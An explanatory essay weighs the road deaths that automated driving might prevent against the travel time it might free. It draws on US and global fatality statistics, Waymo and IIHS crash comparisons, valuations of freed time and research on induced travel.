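# Saving lives versus saving time as the case for automated driving

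## What does it mean to put safety first in automated driving?

In automated driving, a computer system does all of the driving and everyone in the road vehicle is a passenger. Supporters expect two main benefits. Automated cars might kill far fewer people than human drivers do, because computers do not get drunk or look at their phones. People would also get back some of the time they now spend driving. Engineers, economists, regulators and philosophers disagree about how to rank these benefits and what a ranking should change in practice.

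Many lives and much time are at stake in the United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, reports in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) that 39,254 people died in traffic crashes in 2024 and about 36,640 in 2025. The 2025 figure is 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles travelled, or one per 91 million miles. The count includes pedestrians and cyclists as well as people in vehicles, provided they die within 30 days of the crash. Deaths have fallen from 43,230 in 2021, and NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) reports a further fall in the first half of 2026, to 16,750 from 17,175 a year earlier, though almost none of that drop came in the second quarter. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First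 Half of 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure for the same six months, 18,460, because that nonprofit also counts deaths up to 100 days after a crash and deaths on private ground such as parking lots.

American drivers spent about 96 billion hours at the wheel in 2024, or an hour a day for each of 260 million people. The estimate comes from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *American Driving Survey*, for which researchers asked some 5,000 people about their travel the previous day and scaled the answers up to the whole country. It may be a little low, because the survey's mileage is about a tenth below the official figure for that year and passengers' hours are not counted. By this estimate, drivers spent roughly 2.4 million hours, or about 280 years, at the wheel for each person who died on the roads in 2024.

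Road crashes killed 1.16 million people worldwide in 2025, according to the World Health Organization's release *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026). More than half of the people who die on the world's roads are walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle. The 21% is the fall in deaths relative to population since 2011. The number of deaths fell by only 9%, according to *WHO new data* (2026), a notice from the road safety charity iRAP.

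Many cars on sale can steer, brake and accelerate for long stretches, but this is not automated driving. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) distinguishes technology that needs the driver's full engagement from more advanced forms that need none. The usual scale for the steps in between comes from SAE International, an engineering body, and runs from Level 0 to Level 5. In NHTSA's plain-language version, a Level 2 car helps with both steering and speed, but the driver watches the road and stays fully responsible. At Level 3 the system drives, and the human must take over when prompted. At Level 4 it drives without a human driver within a limited service area, and at Level 5 it does so everywhere.

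SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) applies the term "automated driving system" to Levels 3 to 5. The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 is more useful for a dispute about lives and time, because a Level 3 car needs someone in the driver's seat who can drive and who stays awake to take over. Here, "automated driving" means Levels 4 and 5, where the system does all the driving and no human is expected to watch or take over, at least on the roads and in the conditions its approval covers. NHTSA lists the highest levels as unavailable to consumers, who can buy only driver assistance. Most people who have encountered a Level 4 car have encountered it as a taxi.

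### Google's double promise

Google cited both saving lives and saving time when it announced its self-driving car project in October 2010. The project's leader, the Stanford roboticist Sebastian Thrun, wrote that the aim was to "prevent traffic accidents, free up people's time and reduce carbon emissions" (quoted in Guynn, 2010, *Google is testing self-driving cars*). According to a Google passage reproduced in Weintraub (2010), *Would you let Google drive you to work?*, more than 1.2 million people died on the roads each year, and Google believed its technology could cut that number by perhaps half. People also spent an average of 52 minutes commuting each working day, and Google asked readers to imagine spending that time more productively.

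The two halves of the promise are on different scales. The deaths are the whole world's, while the 52 minutes come from the US Department of Transportation. Nor did Google have much to go on for "half". Its cars had covered 140,000 miles, with trained engineers aboard who could take over, and at a rate of one death per 91 million miles nobody can learn anything about deaths from a distance that short. (The crash record of fleets that now run without a driver is a much better guide.)

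Google listed preventing accidents first among the benefits but did not rank the others. Thrun put saving lives first. Smithsonian Magazine's *Google Hits the Road* traces his motivation to the death of his best friend in a car accident and gives his goal as saving a million lives a year, with energy savings among the "other benefits". In a talk covered by the Los Angeles Times' *Google’s Driverless Car project is personal for engineer Sebastian Thrun* (2011), he said he could not bring his friend back, "but I can do something for all the people who've died". Google's commercial interest was more in saving drivers' time because, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Google's self-driving cars will let you spend less time driving* observed at the time, a driver with nothing to do is free to search the internet.

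### What counts as saving time

Saving time through automated driving can mean several benefits, and safety considerations affect them quite differently.

Automated driving may shorten journeys. Thrun thought the technology could eliminate traffic jams, and in its announcement Google imagined "highway trains" of cars that would carry more people on the same roads. Travellers would save this time whether or not they could do anything useful in the car.

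The journey may instead take as long as before, while the traveller does something else. This is what Google had in mind with its 52 minutes. An hour freed this way is presumably worth less than an hour off the journey, since most people would rather be at home than answering email in a moving car. The freed time also comes in short pieces. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, the average drive to or from work lasts 29 minutes, and the average errand, the most common kind of trip, lasts 18, which leaves little time for sleep.

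Automated driving could also serve people who want to travel but currently cannot. In a 2015 filing reported by Time, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin said he hoped to make transport "accessible to those who can't drive". The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimates that about 16 million Americans aged 16 and over do not drive. Some of them could drive but choose not to, and the figure leaves out children and people who still drive but find it hard. A blind man with a hospital appointment wants to get there without having to ask for a lift, whether or not it saves him time. "Convenience" is a poor word for that, and anyone who ranks lives above convenience ought to say whether they also rank lives above this kind of independence.

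Of these benefits, shorter journeys are the most likely to conflict with safety, because one way to shorten a journey is to drive faster. Free time in the car may even reduce this conflict, because a passenger reading a book loses less from a slow ride than a driver does.

### What counts as priority

"Safety first" is just as vague. It can mean that saving lives is the main reason to pursue automated driving, which seems to have been Thrun's view. One way to test whether someone holds this view is to ask if they would still want most of the work to go ahead should automated cars turn out to be exactly as safe as human drivers. If they would, perhaps for the sake of commuters or people who cannot drive, their main reason is something other than saving lives.

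Putting safety first can also be a rule for design, under which engineers choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed or comfort. They constantly have to decide things like how much room the car leaves a cyclist, whether it slows beside a row of parked vans, and how hard it brakes for something that is probably a plastic bag. Someone can accept this rule without thinking that the purpose of automated driving is to save lives. Airlines, for example, exist to transport people, but they still ground a plane if they doubt its engine.

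The last claim, about policy, is that the lives at stake justify putting automated cars on the road faster or spending more public money and effort on them. It needs more support than the other two because it holds only if the cars are safer than the driving they replace, haste does not undo that advantage, and the same money and effort could not save more lives elsewhere.

An argument for one of these claims does not support the others, and sometimes it counts against them. A car so cautious that nobody will ride in it follows the design rule perfectly but saves no one. Someone who wants automated driving mainly to reduce road deaths might well ask for a slightly less cautious car.

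The claims about design and policy also come in two strengths. Under *absolute priority*, no amount of time saved can outweigh any reduction in expected deaths. Suppose a regulator must choose between a software update that would prevent one death a year and another that would save every American driver a minute a day, or about 1.6 billion hours a year in total. A regulator who gives lives absolute priority would choose the first, even if the second saved each driver an hour a day. Time would matter only when two designs had exactly the same expected number of deaths, which almost never happens.

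Under *weighted priority*, the higher good counts for more, but enough of the lower one can outweigh it. Suppose the regulator treats one life as equal to 2 million hours of saved travel (an invented figure). She would prevent the death if the rival update saved a million hours, and she would let it go for 1.6 billion. Written out, if an option prevents *L* deaths and saves *T* hours, she picks the option with the highest

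*w* × *L* + *T*,

where *w* is the number of hours she counts a life as worth, here 2 million. A colleague with absolute priority compares the options on *L* alone and looks at *T* only if the *L*s are equal. Raising *w* brings the two regulators' verdicts closer together, but for any finite *w* there is some number of hours at which they part. Governments settle on something like *w* whenever they put a price on a life and on an hour of travel.

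It is often hard to tell from a slogan how strictly the speaker puts safety first. The head of the WHO, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said in July 2026 that "All road deaths are preventable and none are acceptable", which sounds absolute. But the WHO asks for lower speeds, safer roads and vehicles, and better enforcement, and people who gave lives a very large but finite weight could ask for all of that too.

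### Where the ranking makes a difference

Many decisions about automated driving don't require ranking safety against time. Automation removes human driving mistakes and also frees the time people spend driving. Fewer crashes also mean fewer of the traffic jams they cause. If one car is both safer and quicker than another, someone who gives lives absolute priority and someone who cares only about the commute will both choose it. The ranking matters only where more of one benefit means less of the other, which happens in four main cases.

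Safety and saving time conflict most obviously over speed. Speeding was a factor in 29% of American road deaths in 2024, according to the National Safety Council. Slower driving would not necessarily have prevented all of those deaths, since a speeding driver may also be drunk. Passengers will notice that a car that always keeps to the limit arrives later than cars that speed.

Extra travel is less visible, because nobody decides on it. When travelling becomes cheaper or easier, people do more of it, which transport researchers call *induced travel*. In 2010 Google expected the opposite, with more car sharing and much less car use. At the 2025 death rate, another 100 billion miles, about 3% more than Americans drive now, would lead to about 1,100 more deaths. Safer cars would cause fewer, but as long as they kill anyone, people will gain some of their time at the expense of lives.

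Money spent on automated driving could instead go to other ways of saving lives. NHTSA, for instance, is supporting programmes that let ambulance crews give blood transfusions before patients reach hospital, and it cites research in which this cut deaths among trauma patients with severe bleeding by 37%. A government that puts lives first has to compare automated driving with measures like that one, and the time automated driving saves counts in its favour only if the government gives that time some weight.

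Timing is the most awkward of the four. Suppose a company could release its cars now, when they are somewhat safer than human drivers, or spend two more years making them safer still. About a hundred people die on American roads every day. Early release would prevent some of those deaths and free many hours. It might also cause deaths that a better car would have avoided, and a bad crash could set the technology back by years. Giving lives absolute priority doesn't settle the question, because lives are at stake either way.

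## How many lives could automated driving save?

Almost all the evidence comes from one company, Waymo, which runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in several US areas. It publishes a comparison with human drivers for five of them (Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta), where its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. The cars were in 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone than average drivers would have been over the same distance. They were also in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 82% fewer that set off an airbag.

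The 95% figure is based on very few Waymo crashes. Average drivers would have had about 58 of these serious crashes, and Waymo had three, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. Luck may explain some of the gap, but not most of it. A fleet expected to have almost nine could have had only three by chance, and nine would still be about 85% fewer than 58.

### How Waymo builds its benchmark

Waymo's researchers estimate how often human drivers crash from police records in the places where Waymo's cars operate. They divide the number of passenger vehicles in crashes by the miles people drove there, leaving out freeways, where Waymo has driven little so far. Two human drivers who collide produce one crash but two crashed vehicles, while a Waymo that collides with a human driver adds one vehicle to Waymo's tally. Comparing that tally with the number of human crashes, instead of crashed vehicles,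 would make people look almost twice as safe as they are.

The researchers then adjust for location. Crash rates are higher in dense districts, so they weight each part of a city by its share of Waymo's mileage. They also raise the human figure for injury crashes, because people don't report about 32% of those to the police. They have no such estimate for airbag crashes or serious ones, so they don't adjust those figures, which probably makes human drivers look a little better than they are. Waymo's crashes come from the reports that NHTSA has required of every operator since 2021 under its Standing General Order. Those reports include much smaller collisions than people usually report to the police.

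The benchmark doesn't account for the time of day, although people crash more often late at night, and none of the five areas gets much snow. It also doesn't account for Waymo's cars being newer than most, and newer cars protect people better. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested the effect of car age by comparing insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars seems to explain very little of the difference.

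The benchmark reflects average drivers, who are sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It is the right comparison for estimating lives saved if automated cars replace average drivers. But a robotaxi may replace a sober professional taxi driver, and Waymo has no public figures for comparing its cars with taxi and ride-hail drivers.

The method has passed peer review, on data from fewer miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a study by Waymo's own researchers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than the human benchmark. Of the eleven crash types it examined, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction, 96%. The fleet has since driven nearly five times as far, and the intersection figure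 is still 96%, with 15 injury crashes where average drivers would have had 404.

Rear-end crashes have fallen much less. Waymo's cars were in 88 rear-end crashes that injured someone, against an expected 169. In most of these crashes another driver runs into the Waymo from behind, and the Waymo has only a limited ability to prevent that.

### A count by outsiders

Quartz, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, lists the usual criticisms of these figures: the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, severe crashes are too rare to give large counts, and most of the studies come from Waymo or its partners. The last criticism has been somewhat weaker since July 2026, when the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published its own count.

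Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with every crash report that operators of Level 4 cars had filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered 977 incidents after they removed duplicates. They dropped 239 because the car was on private land, a human was driving, or the incident wasn't really a crash (the arm of a parking gate had hit one car, for example), and two more because the descriptions were missing. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. Two of the three authors had to agree, and they discussed any disagreements.

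The researchers judged that people would or might have reported 22% of the crashes. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Because there were so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from 60% to 75%. The reduction in crashes with injuries was 81%.

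The authors made this judgement 736 times, and they call its subjectivity perhaps the study's main limitation. The paper is also still a preprint. However, the judgements are consistent with police involvement, which operators' reports mentioned in 68% of the crashes that the authors thought reportable and 16% of those that they did not.

The results vary widely by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had two crashes, the rates were about the same. Streetsblog (2026) suggested that the San Francisco figure may simply reflect uneven reporting to the police. The choice of benchmark probably matters too. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Applying Waymo's correction for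 unreported crashes to the IIHS figures makes the two benchmarks almost identical in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's benchmark is still more than three and a half times the IIHS one.

Geography explains some of that difference. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while the cars then stayed roughly within the city of San Francisco, where the streets are crowded. A local benchmark is fairer to the cars, but geography alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap, and the authors also suspected an error in the official mileage. Waymo's 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco is therefore less certain than its 71% reduction in Phoenix.

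Injury rates are also harder to compare because robotaxis drive many miles between customers with nobody inside to be hurt. The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often crashes of automated and human-driven cars injure someone. They do not account for the difference in how often the cars crash. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the seat, and Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag.

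### Other companies' cars

None of this can be assumed to hold for other companies. The law requires them to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Without the mileage, nobody can calculate the other fleets' crash rates.

The record of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, suggests that some fleets are safer than others. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's in San Francisco, though Cruise had driven only about 750,000 driverless miles and Waymo about a million. Teoh and colleagues thought the car was, or might have been, the main cause in 22% of the 41 reportable crashes they found among Cruise's driverless cars, against 16% for Waymo. In October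 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged the person along the road. Cruise stopped driverless operation that month. Uber's programme had ended after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, with a human supervisor at the wheel.

For Zoox, which Amazon owns, Teoh and colleagues counted ten reportable crashes, at least nine of them with a human driver on board, but had no mileage from which to calculate a crash rate. Tesla began carrying passengers in its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, too late for the IIHS study. It put an employee in each car at first, and the crash rate of a supervised car depends on the supervisor as well as the software. Tesla has to file the same crash reports as other companies, but comparing its cars' safety with that of human drivers also requires knowing how far the cars have driven.

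Jang used every company's reports without needing mileage, by comparing types of crash instead of crash rates. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers, the two are equally common. Without Waymo, the ratio was similar, but so few crashes remained that the true ratio could be almost one to two. This method doesn't measure how often the cars crash, since a company whose cars crashed ten times as often could have the same mix of crash types.

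### Why deaths are harder to count than injuries

Deaths matter most here, but they are the hardest outcome to measure because they are so rare. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers are in 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and 0.21 crashes with serious injury or worse. The national death rate in 2025 was 0.011 per million miles (1.10 per 100 million). At that rate, 271 million miles of ordinary driving would result in about three deaths.

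Suppose a fleet drives *m* miles without a death. If its true rate were *r* deaths per mile, the chance of a clean record that long would be

e^(−*r* × *m*).

We can be 95% confident that the fleet is safer than average when an average fleet would have only a 5% chance of doing as well, which happens when *r* × *m* reaches about 3. With *r* at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, *m* is roughly 272 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, set out this reasoning in *Driving to Safety* (2016), but got 275 million miles because they used a slightly lower death rate. They calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Waymo's fleet now covers it in about 16 months.

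One death during the test raises the distance required to pass to about 430 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 570 million.

Waymo cars have now been involved in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving any Level 4 car from July 2021 to December 2024. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo and died after being struck by a second car. In August 2026, after the period covered by Waymo's latest figures, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the police account reported in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's "serious injury or worse" category includes deaths, so at most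 three of the crashes it had counted by June 2026 can have been fatal.

Comparing those crashes with the expected three deaths would be unfair to Waymo. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national toll rises by one, but both cars were in a fatal crash. Waymo's tally includes every fatal crash its cars are in, whoever was at fault. The right comparison is with how often human-driven vehicles are in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 such cases in 222 billion miles of city driving away from freeways, which is 2.2 per 100 million miles and twice the national death rate. At that rate Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes, and they were in three at most. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would be in three or fewer about 15% of the time by chance.

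The direct evidence on deaths is encouraging but weak, and Waymo does not yet report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a significant result. The case that the cars prevent deaths depends mostly on data about serious injuries. Serious and fatal crashes have much the same causes, such as speeding, drunk driving and running red lights, so a car that avoids 95% of serious crashes should avoid a good share of fatal ones. Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, replacing one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions about what everyone else on the road would have done.

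### From one fleet to a whole country

Waymo (2026) reports that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week and estimates that this prevents one crash with serious injury or worse every eight days. The cars cover about 208 million miles a year, and at the national rate human drivers would kill about two people over that distance. Even if Waymo's cars never killed anyone, the current fleet would therefore save roughly two lives a year, out of 36,640 traffic deaths. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, some 16,000 times as many as Waymo's cars.

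Saving "tens of thousands" of lives a year therefore depends on almost everyone using automated cars. If automated cars did 90% of all driving and cut the risk of death by 80%, the sum would be

36,640 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 26,400 lives a year.

The 80% is borrowed from the injury figures, since nobody has measured a reduction in deaths. This is how the answer changes with the two assumptions:

| Share of driving that is automated | Risk of death cut by 50% | Cut by 80% | Cut by 95% |
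|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,800 | 2,900 | 3,500 |
| 50% | 9,200 | 14,700 | 17,400 |
| 90% | 16,500 | 26,400 | 31,300 |

The share of driving that is automated is much less certain than the cut in risk. Within the table's range, an error in the cut in risk can change the estimate of lives saved by a factor of about two, while an error in the share can change it by a factor of nine. Today's share is far below the table's lowest row.

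The calculation also wrongly assumes that all miles are equally dangerous. According to IIHS's *Robot cars won't retire crash-test dummies anytime soon*, interstates accounted for about 33% of American driving in 2014 but only 17% of deaths. If privately owned cars could drive themselves only on interstates, they could drive about a third of all miles without ever crashing and still prevent at most 17% of deaths. The deadliest miles tend to be on fast rural roads without a central barrier. Differences in death rates between states may reflect this. According to NHTSA, in 2025 there were 0.57 deaths per 100 million miles in densely populated Massachusetts and 1.59 in New Mexico.

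Waymo has little experience of such roads. In the IIHS data, nearly half of its crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. None happened where the limit was above 45, compared with a fifth of human drivers' crashes. The cars might do very well on empty rural highways, though nobody has shown this at 65 miles an hour, in the dark, on ice. Many people die on those highways by running off the road with no other vehicle involved, and Waymo's fleet has had only 2 single-vehicle injury crashes where human drivers would have had 72.

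Rural roads are also where robotaxis make the least money, because customers are few and far apart. People there would probably have to buy automated cars. Waymo maintains its own vehicles, maps the streets beforehand and has staff on call to help when a car can't handle a situation, so a ten-year-old private car with a dirty sensor and overdue repairs might not match its safety record.

Even if automated cars were cheap and could go anywhere, old cars would limit the number of lives saved for a long time. Americans buy roughly 16 million new vehicles a year and have close to 300 million on the road, so replacing them all would take nearly two decades even if every vehicle sold from tomorrow could drive itself.

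Because every car runs the same software, a large fleet brings a risk that does not show up in a small one. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past closed ramps into construction zones (Miller 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A person who misreads a closed ramp endangers one car, but a bad update to a hundred million cars could kill many people before anyone noticed the pattern. A good update would help all of those cars just as fast.

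The estimate of 26,400 lives saved could be too low, because most of Waymo's remaining crashes involve a human driver's mistake. Teoh and colleagues thought the Waymo was, or might have been, the main cause in only 10 of the 64 crashes they counted. If nine cars in ten were automated, far fewer human drivers would be left to run into them. The estimate could also be too high. An IIHS analysis of driver error found that better perception and freedom from incapacity would prevent only about a third of crashes, and people may travel more once they no longer have to drive.

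The annual toll of 36,640 American road deaths will change as well. It is already about 6,600 lower than in 2021, and automated cars account for hardly any of that drop. If it keeps falling while the old cars wear out, automated driving will have fewer deaths to prevent.

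## How much time would automated driving free, and would the extra travel cost lives?

Automating all driving in the United States would free about 96 billion hours a year that people now spend at the wheel. Commuting, which Google had in mind in 2010, makes up only about a quarter of those hours, based on the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's figures for the number and duration of trips.

Researchers mostly use stated-choice surveys to estimate what a freed hour is worth compared with an hour cut from the journey. They ask people to choose between imaginary trips that differ in price, length and type of car, then use the choices to infer how much people would pay to avoid an hour of travel. Averaged over two dozen published studies, people would pay about 17 Australian dollars to avoid an hour in an ordinary car and about 12 to avoid an hour in an automated car of their own, which makes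 the automated hour about 30% less of a burden. At that rate, freeing all 96 billion hours would be worth as much to drivers as shortening their journeys by 29 billion hours.

The 30% figure is uncertain. For automated taxis the average is about 19 dollars, no improvement on driving. Huda, Currie and Kamruzzaman (2024), in *Measuring the relative impact of factors influencing autonomous vehicle value*, analysed 24 studies and found no consensus. Income made the most difference. High earners would pay about 8 Australian dollars more than low earners to avoid an hour in an automated car. People without a driving licence would pay 3.70 more than people with one, perhaps because automation doesn't relieve them of driving. The wording of the question also matters. People mind the hour less when researchers tell them to imagine a chauffeur than when researchers describe a car that drives itself.

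It also matters why the hour becomes easier. The transport researcher Patrick Singleton, whose argument appears in *Autonomous Driving and Residential Location Preferences* (2019), expects most of the gain to come from less stress, and less of it from productive work in the car. If he is right, it is not much of a problem that most trips are short, because relief from driving starts as soon as the car moves off. Motion sickness is not much of a problem either, because it mainly affects passengers who try to read or work, and they can look out of the window instead.

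### Do the journeys themselves get shorter?

Robotaxi trips have often taken longer than trips with human drivers. In a 2024 Forbes comparison over 50 rides, Waymo's took twice as long as Uber's or Lyft's, according to Driving Vision News' *Self-Driving Waymos Cost More, Take Twice as Long* (2024). Waymo has driven little on freeways, which probably explains part of the gap, and its cars also drive cautiously. Some passengers still complain of odd detours. One rider in InsideEVs' *Usually My Commute Is 20-30 Minutes* describes a two-minute drive that took twelve, though a few complaints can't show how common such detours are.

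If nearly every car were automated and could communicate with the others, traffic could flow more smoothly and journeys could get shorter. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simulation Study Found a 28 Percent Reduction in Weighted Average Travel Time* (2025) summarises a model of Sydney in which travel times fell by 28% once every car was automated and connected. A fleet like that is a long way off, and some of the gain would disappear if faster roads led people to travel more.

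### What robotaxi riders pay for

Robotaxi riders spend real money, so their choices should be better evidence than choices about hypothetical trips. Obi (2026), the company behind an app that compares ride-hailing prices, found that Waymo charged 12% to 27% more than its human-driven rivals in the San Francisco area. Fares averaged $19.69 for Waymo, $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026). Waymo's customers also waited longer, an average of 5.74 minutes against 3.28 for Uber, mostly because Waymo runs short of cars between 4 and 6 p.m., according to This Life Mag's *Waymo Closes in on Uber and Lyft Prices* (2026). The price gap was wider in Obi's first study, in spring 2025, yet 70% of the people who had used Waymo preferred it to Uber or Lyft, Automotive World reported.

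These customers get a car with no stranger in it, but they gain no free time over Uber passengers, who don't have to drive either. In a 2024 survey by the market research company JD Power, 77% of riders preferred a robotaxi to a human-driven car at the same price for a private conversation, though riders preferred a human driver in places they didn't know well. In a University of Southern California survey reported in *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026), 21% of women in Los Angeles County called driverless rides safe from harassment or crime, while 13% said the same of rides with a driver. Some riders are also drawn by novelty. JD Power's first study of robotaxis found that 40% of riders had tried one out of general curiosity.

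In Wuhan, where robotaxis have operated on a large scale since early 2024, over 70% of the people surveyed for *From Trial to Deployment* (2025) found the rides comfortable and more than 58% found the fares affordable. But these results don't show how much a commuter would pay to stop driving. The stated-choice surveys are still the main evidence on that question.

### How an easier hour becomes a longer drive

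Whether someone makes a trip depends on the time it takes as well as the money, so making travel time less unpleasant can induce more travel. Suppose, using invented figures, that a trip takes an hour and costs $10 in fuel and wear, and that the driver would pay $20 to avoid the hour. She goes only if the trip is worth more than $30 to her. If the hour bothers her 30% less in an automated car, it counts as $14 and the total falls to $24. She will then also make the trips that are worth between $24 and $30 to her.

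She may also drive to a better shop farther away, give up the bus, or eventually move to a bigger house an hour from work. The car can also travel without her. These empty trips are the cheapest because they use none of her time. Sending the car to collect a parcel costs her $10, while going herself used to cost $30. Congestion eventually discourages some of this extra travel, because more cars on the road make each trip take longer.

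Estimates of the extra travel depend heavily on how burdensome modellers assume travel time will be. *Automated and Connected Driving* (2024), a review, cites a model of the Chicago area in which miles rose by 3% when a fifth of cars were automated and the burden of travel time fell by 25%. Miles rose by 79% when every car was automated, the burden fell by 75% and the roads could carry 77% more traffic. *How emerging time-use patterns explain travel behaviour* (Xue, Pudāne and Kroesen, 2025) calls the findings on automated cars, remote work and digital life "frequently divergent or inconclusive".

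### The chauffeur experiment

Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles*, used chauffeurs to simulate owning an automated car, which avoided assumptions about the burden of travel time. Between August 2019 and March 2020 they gave 43 households around Sacramento, California, a chauffeur for 60 hours a week, most for one week and nine for two. The chauffeur drove one of the household's own cars, and the household could ride in it, lend it to friends or send it on errands, as it could with an automated car. The household still paid for fuel, tolls and parking. The researchers tracked the cars and the adults' phones, and compared the chauffeur weeks with ordinary ones.

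The households' car mileage rose by 60%. Nearly half of the extra miles came from trips with only the chauffeur aboard, and without those trips the rise was 33%. Most of the chauffeur-only miles were for picking someone up or going home, sometimes to avoid paying for parking downtown. Household members made hardly any more trips, but they went farther. They also made about 70% fewer trips by public transport.

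Mileage rose by 18% in families with children, who already had full schedules, and by 121% among older participants. After two days, one older participant wrote to the researchers that "I've already gone to two places I would never have driven to". In another household, a person whose disability prevented them from driving had travelled everywhere by public transport. The chauffeur halved their one-hour commute, so the extra car travel saved them time.

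There are reasons to think the 60% increase is too high. The researchers invited 862 households and signed up 50 (the pandemic stopped the last seven from taking part), and two-thirds of the participants agreed that they couldn't wait for automated cars. Some used the service more because they knew it was temporary. Leaving out trips that started or ended outside the region lowers the increase to 44%, and six of the nine households with two weeks of service travelled less by car in the second. A few dozen households also can't cause the congestion that a whole city of automated cars would, which might discourage some trips.

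But 70% of participants said they would have used a real automated car more. Some felt awkward about keeping a chauffeur waiting or talking in front of one, and they had to book the hours in advance. They also had no time to change where they lived or worked. An increase in travel of a third or more therefore seems plausible for people who own automated cars, but 60% across a whole country is probably too high.

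Robotaxis may add less traffic than private cars because some of their trips replace taxi trips. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) cites data from the company Gridwise showing that Los Angeles ride-hailing drivers have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived. This is consistent with Waymo taking some of their customers, but it doesn't show how many of Waymo's passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home. Robotaxis also add traffic by driving empty. In a study reported by Streetsblog SF (2026), they spent as much time without passengers as ordinary taxis. They have to spread out across the city from a depot, while human drivers start from wherever they live.

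### When extra miles cancel the safety gain

If *c* is the cut in the risk of death per mile and *g* is the growth in miles, the new toll as a share of the old one is

(1 − *c*) × (1 + *g*).

If automated driving cut the risk of death per mile by 80% and people travelled 50% more miles, road deaths would fall by 70%, since 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. At the 2025 level of 36,640 American deaths, that would leave about 11,000 a year. Without the extra travel there would be about 7,300, so the extra travel would cause some 3,700 deaths a year, but automation would still save more than 25,000 lives.

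The result is different if the cars are only slightly safer than human drivers. With a 10% cut in risk, 11% more miles would bring deaths almost back to their original level, because 0.9 × 1.11 is about 1. In general, the gain disappears when the growth in miles, *g*, reaches *c* / (1 − *c*), where *c* is the cut in risk. Miles would have to double to cancel a 50% cut and reach five times their original level to cancel an 80% cut. The 60% increase in the chauffeur experiment would outweigh any cut below 37.5%.

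For cars as safe as Waymo's appear to be, no plausible amount of extra travel would cancel the safety gain. The greater worry is technology that makes driving easier without making it much safer, and driver assistance may already be doing this. Route Fifty's *Driverless Cars Won’t Be Good for the Environment* (2022) describes interviews with 36 owners of partly automated cars, who generally said they were more willing to sit in traffic and took more long trips. If their cars are 10% safer per mile, driving just 11% more would cancel the benefit.

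The formula is too simple because it treats every extra mile as equally dangerous. Empty miles should cause fewer deaths than others because there are no passengers to be killed, though the car could still kill a pedestrian. Some of the chauffeured households said the service let them travel when they were tired or had been drinking. In cases where they would otherwise have driven themselves, automation would replace some of the most dangerous miles.

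### Convenience as a way of saving lives

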